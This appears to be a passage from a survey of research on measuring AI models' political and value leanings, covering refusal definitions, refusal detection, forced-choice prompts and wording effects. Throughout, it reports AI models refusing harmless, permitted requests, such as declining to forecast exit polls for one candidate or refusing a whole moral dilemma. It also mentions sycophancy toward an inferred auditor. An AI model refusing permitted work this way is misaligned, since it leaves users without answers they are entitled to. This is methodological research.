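A system prompt can also determine whether a model gives an answer that can be scored. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts they had written and with no system prompt. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of detail, from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to explicit rules that also covered doubtful cases, and three wordings at each level. Each model received the same requests under every prompt. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless but sounded alarming.

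A model that refuses more often has not necessarily become better at recognising harm. It may have learned from the prompt to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case it refuses more of the harmful ones only. Or it may have lowered its threshold for refusing, in which case it refuses more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then:

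discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. If a new prompt raises those rates to 93 and 31 percent, *d′* stays at about 2 but *c* falls to about −0.5, so only the threshold for refusing has changed. If the new prompt instead changes the rates to 93 and 7 percent, *c* stays at 0 and *d′* rises to about 3.

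In the experiment, system prompts mainly moved the threshold for refusing, *c*. Its average was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models moved in that direction. At a *d′* of 2.4, close to the study's average, this difference would raise refusals from about 74 to 82 percent of harmful requests and from about 4 to 7 percent of harmless ones. More detailed prompts lowered *c* from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d′* rose from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be chance. The choice of prompt family also affected *d′*, but less than it affected *c*, and the effect varied between models.

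The result is most reliable for the ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests under each prompt. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received at most 30 in this part of the study because of the cost. A small Llama model classified the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105.

The main analysis also leaves out the no-prompt condition, which has no level of detail to compare, so the study is better evidence about differences between prompts than about the effect of having one. The no-prompt condition may also have differed between models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth left out the system message but kept each model's own chat template. One of their models, Qwen2.5-72B, is from the series whose templates contain a default prompt.

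An opinion survey has no list of items that a model ought to refuse, so researchers cannot calculate *d′* for it directly, but the distinction still matters for interpreting non-answers. If a model answers 60 of the 62 Political Compass statements without a system prompt and 45 with a safety-first prompt, the 15 additional non-answers could mean that the model treats those statements as too contested to answer, or that the prompt made it more reluctant in general. A researcher could check by mixing in questions that nobody disputes, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and counting how many the model also declines. Similarly, a prompt that favours direct answers may raise coverage without showing that the model has acquired more opinions.

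The extra non-answers would probably not be random either. If the model stops answering the most contested statements first, its coordinate can move even though its remaining answers stay the same.

The kind of non-answer also depends on the prompt. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, prompts about clarification raised the share of replies that asked for more information from 32 to 47 percent, and prompts about refusing raised the share of refusals from 16 to 21 percent. A model that responds to the tax statement with "What do you mean by rich?" has not answered, but it has not refused either. Two prompts could therefore produce the same coverage, one because the model asks for clarification more often and the other because it refuses more often.

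### Tests on value questionnaires

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the system prompt while keeping a value questionnaire fixed. Most change other parts of the prompt. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), five language models each rewrote the instructions for a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The new wording had a moderate effect on the answers, but decisions in concrete scenarios stayed highly stable. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that elicit a model's values in particular situations. The prompts mostly gave the same result for whether a value was encouraged, discouraged or neutral, but differed more on how strongly. The way the prompt defined each value mattered more than the framing of the context, which made little difference. This gives some reason to think that general introductions have little effect, but neither study shows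 what happens when a researcher adds or removes a system prompt.

*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) changes the system prompt, but scores generated dialogue instead of questionnaire answers. The baseline prompt told the model only that it was having a conversation. The alternative added that its responses were based on a specific value, and the score for expressing that value rose from 0.57 to 0.83. However, the researchers also changed the command that followed, from "Generate a short response" to one that named the value, so the rise can't be attributed to the system prompt alone.

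The closest thing to a direct test comes from journalists. In July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that some media information was biased, and that users complained of a turn to the right. The New York Times then measured the change, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. To approximate earlier versions of the public chatbot, they supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

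FlowingData (2025) quotes a result in which more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, particularly those about the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. On a single left-right score, much of this movement would have cancelled out, and the new prompt would have appeared to have less effect than it did. A test with separate economic and social axes would have been more likely to show both shifts. The counts do not measure how far each answer moved, and some answers might have changed between runs even with the same prompt.

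The Decoder also mentions a separate version for businesses, called "Unprompted Grok". xAI later withdrew some changes to the public version that had led to extreme or offensive replies. A value profile of Grok from that summer therefore needs to specify the version and the date.

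## What counts as a refusal and when models refuse

A published refusal rate depends both on the model's replies and on the researcher's rule for sorting them. Take the tax statement from the Political Compass Test again, with its four options from strongly disagree to strongly agree. A model can leave the researcher without a score in at least seven ways:

| Kind of non-answer | Invented example |
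|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I won't take a position on taxing the rich." |
| Disclaimer of opinions | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." |
| Arguments for both sides | "High taxes may discourage investment, but they also pay for public services." |
| One-sided essay with no option picked | "The rich can easily afford to pay more, and here is why." |
| Listed "refused" or "don't know" option | "5. Don't know" |
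| Format error | "Disagree", when the software accepts only a digit |
| Content block | No text, only a notice that the provider stopped the reply |

In a format error, the model has answered but the software has failed to read the answer. A one-sided essay also contains a view, which a human reader could place on the scale. A disclaimer is harder to classify, because the model may go on to pick an option in the next sentence. When a response is replaced by a content block, the researcher has no text to interpret.

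Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024), in *CIVICS*, got several of these replies when they asked models whether a single statement, an Italian LGBTQI group's criticism of Giorgia Meloni's supporters, was true. Llama 3 answered yes, Command-R answered no, and Gemma replied that it was "unable to provide subjective opinions or political endorsements".

The meaning of a listed "refused" or "don't know" option depends on the question. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, analysed predictions that language models made during the 2024 US presidential election. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would choose "Favorable", "Unfavorable" or "Omit" when an exit poll asked for their opinion of a candidate. In September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42, 51 and 7 percent for Kamala Harris. The 7 percent is an estimate of how many voters would give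 no opinion, so the model answered in full. Picking "Omit" would have been a refusal if the researcher had asked for the model's own opinion.

### How the coding rule changes the count

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, using 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning was requested. In one part of the study, the models rated how acceptable an action was, for instance from 0 to 10. Across the whole study, 4.3 percent of replies were flagged as refusals, and the great majority of these were responses to two versions of a dilemma about a vet.

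Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception, because 118 of its 121 flagged replies still contained the model's own text. In these replies the model discussed the dilemma but declined to rate a moral question on a numerical scale. Of the 118, 81 concerned assisted suicide. Huang regards all 118 as failures to follow the format, which the flagging rule had caught along with real refusals. The label did not affect the moral scores, because Huang left out both kinds of reply, but it would change a published refusal count for this model from 121 to 3.

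A researcher can also design the categories so that fewer replies count as non-answers. Before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write Swedish texts, such as essays and speeches, about 107 policy proposals. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into six categories:

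- only pro, if the text mentions nothing on the other side
- mostly pro, if it favours the proposal but includes at least one caveat
- neutral or ambivalent, which also covers purely descriptive and unclear texts
- mostly con
- only con
- refusal, if the model declines or avoids the task, whatever its reason

The first five categories receive scores from +2 to −2, so a one-sided essay scores +2 or −2 and a balanced essay scores 0. Both count as answers here, but they would count as non-answers on a test that requires the model to name one of four options.

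This matters most for OpenAI's model, which the study accessed as GPT Chat Latest. The model refused only 0.2 percent of the requests. When the prompt did not ask for a particular side, at least half of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. If it responded to the Political Compass Test with the same kind of text, its coverage would be very low instead of almost complete, because that test has no neutral option and most of its replies would be non-answers.

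Bruinsma and colleagues treated blank replies as missing data rather than as refusals. Of 148,302 attempts, 1,952 produced blank replies, and 1,720 of these came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. All but one of the DeepSeek blanks were logged as having reached the length limit, perhaps because the model had used up its allowance on reasoning that the user doesn't see. The reported refusal rate for DeepSeek was 2.9 percent, but it would have been about 9.7 percent if the blanks had counted as refusals. Treating them as missing seems right, given the length limit, but a reader needs both figures to know how often DeepSeek produced a usable text.

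### Detecting refusals with software

Studies of this size produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers use software to find the non-answers. The simplest method is string matching, which searches each reply for fixed wording. Parikh and colleagues searched for the words "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit" and took the percentage attached to each, using the midpoint when a model gave a range. Others search for typical refusal phrases, such as "As an AI".

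String matching takes little compute, and anyone with the replies can repeat it exactly. But a list of refusal phrases misclassifies replies in both directions. It would count "As an AI I have no opinions, but the evidence points to Disagree" as a refusal, even though the reply gives an answer, and it would probably miss a refusal such as "That is for voters to decide".

A search for the answer itself can fail because of punctuation. Huang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply with a plus or minus sign, and the model often put a backslash in front of it, a common way to stop software treating the sign as formatting. A strict search recognised 12 percent of the answers, and 97.5 percent after Huang removed the formatting. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting, the strict search failed on 2,400 of 6,912 yes-no replies, though 2,399 of those contained a readable answer. The model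 had put both the word and a full stop inside emphasis marks.

The strict search recognised between 44 and 78 percent of Sonnet 4.6's answers, depending on the wording of the question and the order of the options. It also recognised more answers on dilemmas where the model's ratings showed a stronger view, with a correlation of 0.50. A researcher who dropped the unrecognised replies would therefore have given too much weight to those dilemmas. Format errors can thus bias a score in much the same way as refusals.

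A trained classifier is usually a small language model trained on replies that people have sorted into refusals and answers. It can recognise wording that no list contains, and running it on a large set of replies takes little computing power. However, it reproduces the definition that those people used. If they sorted replies to dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, the training data may include few polite essays that avoid a question about taxes. A researcher would need to test the classifier on a hand-sorted sample of replies to the questionnaire itself, because the human rater in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study often disagreed with the final labels.

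The third method is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that receives the reply and written definitions of the categories. The researcher can change the definitions without training anything, and can ask the judge to separate disclaimers from balanced essays. Huang tested this method with two judges from different model families. Models stated in their own words what they would do in each dilemma, and the judges decided which course each reply had chosen, or whether it had made no clear choice. The judges agreed on the choice in all 22,471 replies where both found a clear one. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether the model had made a choice.

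Huang then read 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels. When Huang and a judge both thought a reply made a choice, they almost always agreed on which choice it made. They agreed less often on whether a reply made a choice at all, in 88 percent of cases for one judge and 78 percent for the other. Huang had picked borderline cases, so these figures understate agreement on ordinary replies. They still suggest that a judge is better at identifying which choice a reply makes than at deciding whether it makes one, which is the judgment a refusal rate depends on.

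The refusal rates in the Swedish study depend on one judge's labels. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 replies for two people to code, but they had not finished that check when they published. The rates were between 0.1 and 2.9 percent, so a few wrong labels could change the order of the models. People can sort a smaller set of non-answers by hand, as Röttger and colleagues did with 100 invalid replies.

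### Refusals by experimental condition

Random refusals would make a score less precise without biasing it. But Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found that the number of non-answers often depended on what else was in the prompt. They repeated four political science experiments with ten models, without giving the models personas. In the original experiments, people read about a policy and then said how much they supported it. The researchers varied the information and motivation that people received beforehand.

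Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10 percent of its answers were missing in any condition. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers about their support in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not give enough in any. The researchers then used a chi-squared test, which compares the number of missing answers in each type of condition with the number expected if missing answers were spread evenly.

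The first experiment was about a 2007 energy law. Some prompts told the respondent that they would later have to justify their choice of party, others that they would have to justify their opinion, and the rest had no such instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to answer without one. The older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt mentioned justifying a choice of party. That instruction was therefore associated with fewer non-answers in the first two models and more in the third.

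In the third experiment, on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill, six models had high rates of non-response in the control condition, where the prompt gave no arguments or party positions. One possible explanation is that a model given arguments can treat the question as a request to weigh them, while a bare question is only a request for the model's own view. Pate and colleagues did not test this, but it would matter for value questionnaires, whose items are mostly bare statements.

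In an early run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic retired before the study was finished, answered only 6 of 47 prompts about drilling and none of 47 about the DREAM Act in the control condition. The researchers say that when the model refused, it cited the fact that an AI model has no opinions on certain issues. The experiment measures opinion as a change from the control condition, so without those answers it has no baseline for the other conditions.

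Some missing answers in this study may be replies that reached the length limit rather than refusals. Models that reason before answering gave too few answers in 11 of 20 combinations of model and experiment, compared with 7 of 20 for the other models. Hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, which the researchers had already doubled to 2,000 tokens for reasoning models because so many answers were missing in early tests. In the fourth experiment, the non-answers showed no clear pattern.

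### Refusals by candidate, topic and language

Parikh and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, gave usable percentages when asked to predict how voters would rate Donald Trump. When the prompt named Kamala Harris instead, with no other change, the model often replied, "I will not speculate on or predict the results of hypothetical exit poll questions." The prompt asked for a forecast of other people's answers, so the model did not need an opinion of its own to respond.

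Parikh and colleagues suspect that companies trained their models to avoid election predictions. But a general rule against predictions would have covered both candidates, so it can't fully explain this case. The refusals also changed the comparison between the candidates, because only the results for Trump include Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers warn that the models left in the analysis may be the ones most willing to give confident numbers.

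Pistilli and colleagues looked for patterns across topics and languages. They collected 699 statements in five languages from governments, parties, campaign groups and news agencies. Five chat models had to say whether each statement was true and then explain. The models received the French, German, Italian and Turkish statements twice, once in the original and once in English. Command-R, acting as judge, rated how far each reply agreed with its statement and had a sixth option for refusals. It labelled 351 replies as refusals:

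| Topic | Refusals | Approximate share of replies on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQI rights | 110 | 6% |
| Social welfare | 99 | 5% |
| Immigration | 75 | 6% |
| Disability rights | 64 | 6% |
| Surrogacy | 3 | 2% |

The evidence that these models avoided particular topics is weak. Pistilli and colleagues take the counts as evidence that LGBTQI rights and immigration are especially sensitive for the models, but the dataset has many more statements on some topics than on others. The shares in the last column, calculated from the number of statements and versions, are nearly the same for every topic except surrogacy. Individual models did, however, refuse different statements within a topic.

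The difference between languages is larger. The models refused the German statements 77 times in English translation and 29 times in the original. They refused the Italian statements 52 times in English and 23 times in Italian. Each comparison uses the same statements and models in both languages, so subject matter can't explain the differences. However, Command-R, which labelled the refusals, may have recognised them more easily in English. It was also one of the five models tested, and by its own labels it refused least often, 8 times.

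Qwen 1.5 produced 257 of the 351 refusals, so the overall pattern mostly describes that model. The most common phrase in Qwen's English refusals was about lacking access to real-time information, while Llama's was about responses that perpetuate something harmful. A researcher who counts both as avoidance of a sensitive topic would misread many of Qwen's replies, where the stated reason is missing information rather than objectionable content.

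### Refusals by model setting and date

Huang's vet dilemma produced the sharpest differences between models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 6,064 prompts about it, while GPT-5.6 Luna refused none. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to rate the two versions on a scale, it refused at least 471 of 480 prompts with reasoning off or at low effort, but none when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens. Over the whole study, the model typically used only seven tokens of that allowance, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference.

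Sonnet 4.6 also answered the vet dilemma in an earlier round of data collection but later began refusing it, although its name had not changed. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different coverage because they ran in different months or used different reasoning settings. Refusals can also depend on who the user appears to be.

### What selective refusal does to an average

Suppose a questionnaire has ten items, each scored from −2 to +2. If a model answered them all, it would score −1 on six uncontroversial items and +1 on four controversial ones, an average of −0.2. If it refuses the four controversial items, the average of its remaining answers is −1. The refusals make the model's leaning look much stronger, even though its views have not changed.

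Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. If one model refuses items about immigration and another refuses items about religion, their averages cover different sets of questions. Repeating the test does not help, because each model will tend to refuse the same items.

Leaving refusals out of an average may hardly matter when they are rare. In the Swedish study, Grok 4.3 wrote 77 texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender: 12 in favour, 25 neutral, 37 against and three refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues include refusals when reporting how often each kind of reply occurred, but leave them out of the average position because a refusal has no direction. The average is −0.46, and three more texts could not have moved it far.

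A low refusal rate across a whole study is less reassuring, because the refusals may all fall on a few items. Huang's overall refusal rate was 4.3 percent, but some models refused every version of the vet dilemma they received. Huang therefore compared all the models on the other 18 dilemmas and reported the two vet items separately.

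## Telling the model that it must choose

When a model responds to a questionnaire with essays and disclaimers instead of "Agree" or "Disagree", researchers can add a forced-choice instruction. One extra sentence is often enough to go from almost no usable answers to a complete set, which can then be scored with the usual formula. Researchers disagree about what such a score means, because the model took a side only when told to.

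The dispute goes back to Röttger and colleagues, who began with a review of earlier work. In February 2024 they found 57 articles that mentioned both the political compass and language models, and 12 of these gave the test to a model. Ten used a prompt meant to make the model pick one of the four options. The other two let the model write freely and used software to sort its answers into agreement and disagreement. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model. The early finding that chatbots lean left therefore came mostly from forced answers by one family of models.

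### Answers with and without the instruction

In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 statements to ten chat models. They listed the four options and asked for the model's opinion, but did not tell it to pick one. They then repeated the test with their four increasingly forceful instructions, two of them plain and two with an added threat of harm. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these figures are history:

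| Model | Scorable answers without the instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with every version |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best in its mildest version |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Plain versions worked, threats of harm backfired |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Plain versions worked, threats of harm backfired |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | One answer | At least 80.6% |
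| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | None | At least 80.6%, more with stronger versions |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Worked best in its mildest version |
| GPT-4, June and November 2023 | None | Few or no answers with any version |

Without the instruction, the tenth model, Llama 2 70B, fell between the two smaller Llama 2 models, and the instruction affected it in the same way. Even the most compliant model left 15 of the 62 statements without a score.

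Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the replies that their software could not score, ten from each model. In 95 of them the model wrote that it could not express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused to provide an answer in only 6. The count of 6 depends on a narrow definition of refusal, which excludes replies that disclaimed opinions and then set out both sides. A researcher who treats every disclaimer as a refusal would report 95 percent. The count of 6 is also the least reliable of these numbers, because the two readers disagreed about 18 replies, and in ten of those only one of them had chosen the label "refusal".

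Pressing models harder to choose did not reliably produce more answers, which makes models hard to compare. When all models get the same instruction, some answer every question and others almost none. Giving each model the version that works best on it produces more answers, but the models are then no longer answering the same prompt.

A mild instruction was enough to make many later open-weight models choose an answer. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families. They used 14 languages and 11 wordings, and the only constraint was the instruction "Only give one choice". In English, the three Qwen3 models always gave a scorable answer, and the other four failed to do so 0.3 to 1.8 percent of the time.

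In other languages, the figure for unscorable replies was higher, reaching 24.8 for Aya Expanse 32B in Persian and 29.3 for Llama 3.1 8B in Russian. The paper's text gives these figures as percentages, but its table caption describes them as average counts. If they are counts, Llama gave unscorable replies to nearly half of the 62 Russian statements, and the English rates would also be somewhat higher, at up to 3 percent.

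Gurgurov and colleagues did not run the test without the constraint, so their near-complete English coverage cannot show whether the newer models had become more willing to take sides or only better at following instructions. They acknowledge that forcing a response may not capture how a model behaves naturally.

### A different word in the question

A complete answer sheet can still give an unstable score. Röttger and colleagues took the two models that had complied best, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the November version of GPT-3.5, and kept the options and the forced-choice instruction the same. They changed only the opening question, using ten wordings that a person would treat as equivalent. These pairs of wordings produced large shifts:

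| Model | Opening question | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | "What is your perspective on" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | "How do you perceive" | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model moved about three points across the compass, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. When the prompt used the verb "perceive", Mistral's position was more left-wing and GPT-3.5's was more centrist. A researcher therefore cannot correct one model's score by subtracting the effect of a wording measured on another model.

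Answers to individual statements also reversed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14.

Still, the models were not answering at random. Both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, whereas random answers would centre on the middle of the compass. Under the scoring weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, scores from random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. Ten random answer sheets would therefore typically span about 6 points and nearly 4 points respectively, more than the shifts in the table. The wording test casts more doubt on precise coordinates, and on rankings of models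 that lie close together, than on the general direction.

The follow-up studies mostly confirm that wording matters, though its effect is uneven. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, ran the test on four small open-weight models with ten prompts. They also varied three text-generation settings, including temperature. These settings made little difference, except for one that affected some models. The prompt had a statistically significant effect on the economic score of all four models but clearly changed the social score of only one, Gemma 3 4B.

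Kamal and colleagues regard this as a reason to doubt the test because, they write, people do not change their answers when the framing of a question changes. That overstates the contrast. Survey researchers have documented wording effects in people since at least the 1970s. Röttger and colleagues cite some of that work and claim that the instability in language models is much more extreme.

Debevc and colleagues built wording into the measurement itself. For each of their Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models they sampled 300 combinations of prompt features, including the instruction, the language and the order of the options, and reported the average coordinate. They split the uncertainty into two parts. If *C* is the coordinate on one axis and *s* is a particular version of the prompt, then:

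Var(*C*) = average over *s* of Var(*C* given *s*) + variance over *s* of the mean of *C* given *s*

The first term measures how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and the second measures how much they change from one prompt to another. A study that uses only one prompt cannot measure the second term, however often it repeats the test. Across the 300 combinations, the wording of the instruction, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the coordinates, although the average position of most models was still left-libertarian.

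The order and format of the answer options have a similar effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five large models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, and separately had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the answer format for a cultural difference.

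### Letting the model write its answer

Röttger and colleagues also removed the list of options. They gave the same two models ten situations where a person might state an opinion, such as writing a blog post, speaking on a podcast or answering a reporter in the street. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing or doing neither. Two researchers checked 200 of the texts by hand, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs for 99 percent of the Mistral texts and all of the GPT-3.5 texts.

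On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of the written answers. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

The open-ended prompts also told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, so the experiment compares two kinds of forced answer and does not show how the models behave when nobody forces them to choose. The open-ended prompts also removed the list of options, added a scene such as a podcast, and changed the form of the demand for a choice. Any of these changes could have contributed to the shift.

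Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were generally more right-wing on economic questions and more libertarian on social ones, but this is based on a small number of changes. The reported percentages imply that for GPT-3.5, 4 of the 6 changes on economic questions were toward the right and 11 of the 13 on social questions were toward the libertarian side. For Mistral, the counts were 7 of 10 and 9 of 13.

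Because every change was from agreement to disagreement, acquiescence bias is also a possible explanation, and a simpler one than a change of ideology. Both people and language models can show this bias, which is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political framing, gives it as a reason to collect open text alongside ratings. If the two models agreed too readily when they picked from a list, or disagreed too readily when they wrote, their coordinates would move in a direction that depended on the test's wording. For example, a model moves to the right if it stops agreeing with "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold", and to the left if it stops agreeing with "The rich are too highly taxed". A questionnaire with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements on each subject would make it easier to tell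 a change of view from a change in the habit of agreeing.

The answers were more stable in free text, but still not fully stable. Mistral contradicted itself across the ten situations on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13, compared with 14 and 23 in the multiple-choice test. A model that disagrees with nearly everything will look consistent, so the same tendency to disagree may explain part of this improvement.

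Debevc and colleagues found in English-language tests that newer models' coordinates shifted systematically when the models had to reason in free text, or chat about the statement, before choosing an option.

Replacing options with free text also moves some of the decisions from the model to whoever codes the text. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models for stereotypes, partly with questions that do not contain enough information to answer. On these questions, Mistral 7B had the highest bias score when the models had to pick an option (+16.4 percent) and the lowest when they wrote freely (+1.4 percent). But the researchers had another model code the written answers, with instructions to label every expression of uncertainty as "unknown". The paper warns that the lower score shows less measured bias but does not prove that the underlying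 bias is smaller.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, went a step further than Röttger and colleagues by also dropping the demand for a clear stance. They gave five models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, and a second survey, in four formats:

- the original options
- the same options in reverse order
- free text with the instruction to take a clear stance
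- free text with the invitation "Feel free to express yourself"

GPT-4o matched each written answer to the nearest point on the survey's scale. The researchers then compared the models' answers with survey data from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. Their more forgiving score gives partial credit for near misses, so that 100 means perfect agreement and an answer one step away on a ten-point scale still earns 89. For English prompts, the averages over the five models work out as follows:

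| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 69 | 73 | 59 |
| Reversed options | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Free text, clear stance | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Free text, no demand | 72 | 72 | 67 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a culture better when researchers do not force their responses. The averages support this for the United States, but barely for the other two countries. For Germany, demanding a clear stance gave the worst result of the four. Individual models also differed. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the German answers with the original options, scoring 89, compared with 75 when it could write freely.

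Each score comes from only ten questions, and the free-text versions changed the questions as well as the format. The survey asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, while the free-text prompt asks for an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone with moderate views could choose 6 on the scale and still reject the statement.

Every prompt also told the model to imagine being a married, university-educated man of 52 from the country being studied. The results therefore show how well the models portray such a man. The persona may also explain why so few replies lacked a score, since a model playing a man from Berlin may be less likely to reply that an AI has no opinions. Even when the prompt did not demand a choice, GPT-4o could classify all but 5.25 percent of the German answers and 7 percent of the American ones.

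The unclassifiable replies were mostly about God and abortion, and they occurred only for Germany and the United States, not for Bangladesh or, in a further test, the Philippines. Kabir and colleagues suggest that replies such as calling faith a private matter reflect German and American individualism. That would explain the pattern, but the models may instead have a more definite stereotype of what a Bangladeshi or Filipino man believes about God. Either way, a list of options would have hidden the difference, because every model picked a number when it had to.

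### What a forced answer shows

Some researchers have defended forcing a choice as a way to avoid disclaimers. Ghafouri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such a prompt gives a model the freedom to "manifest its inherent biases". Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes a side only because the prompt tells it to, its choice is poor evidence of its default behaviour.

The claim about inherent bias has some support. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor (2026)* repeated three common political tests on six frontier models, using the default prompt of earlier studies, and all six leaned left on all three. Forced answers would not lean the same way so consistently if they were only noise.

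A forced preference can also survive some reasoning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured whether seven models favoured China when they had to pick one of two options, then repeated the test but let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. In six of the seven, the preference stayed in the same direction. This makes it less likely that the original result came only from a habit of starting a reply with a particular letter. But the prompt still required a final A or B, so the test cannot show what the models would have written if they had been free not to choose.

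Khan and colleagues tested that more directly by adding a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, with Pakistan above China and China above the United States. Their prompts offered two outcomes and no way to call them equal. Khan and colleagues compared every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each, on a four-point scale with no middle option and a five-point scale that included "No preference". GPT-4o produced a ranking of countries on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

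This is strong evidence against reading the forced ranking as GPT-4o's considered view of whose life matters more, but the ranking is not meaningless. Each pair appeared in both orders, which would have cancelled out a simple habit of picking the first option, so something about the countries' names must have influenced the choice. That could be a faint preference or an association between certain countries and greater need. The neutral answer is also ambiguous, since a model may have learned to give it whenever a question compares the worth of human lives.

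A forced answer is therefore best read as what the model tends to choose when it must choose. This matters wherever software does make a model choose, for instance between two job applicants. Even then, the choice can depend on how the model is asked. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

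Evidence from inside a model does not support the stronger claim either. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics or history. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, though not always the same one. It completed "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy, and "Abortion access in America should be" with an argument for abortion rights. The instruction-tuned model gave balanced descriptions, and its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

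Tam found that the partisan direction remained after the training, and that researchers could amplify it to produce partisan text. This fits the idea that a neutral reply can hide something, though here it hides knowledge of both parties' language rather than a commitment to one of them. The instruction-tuned model's internal scores clustered slightly on the Republican side, while forced-choice tests usually place models on the left.

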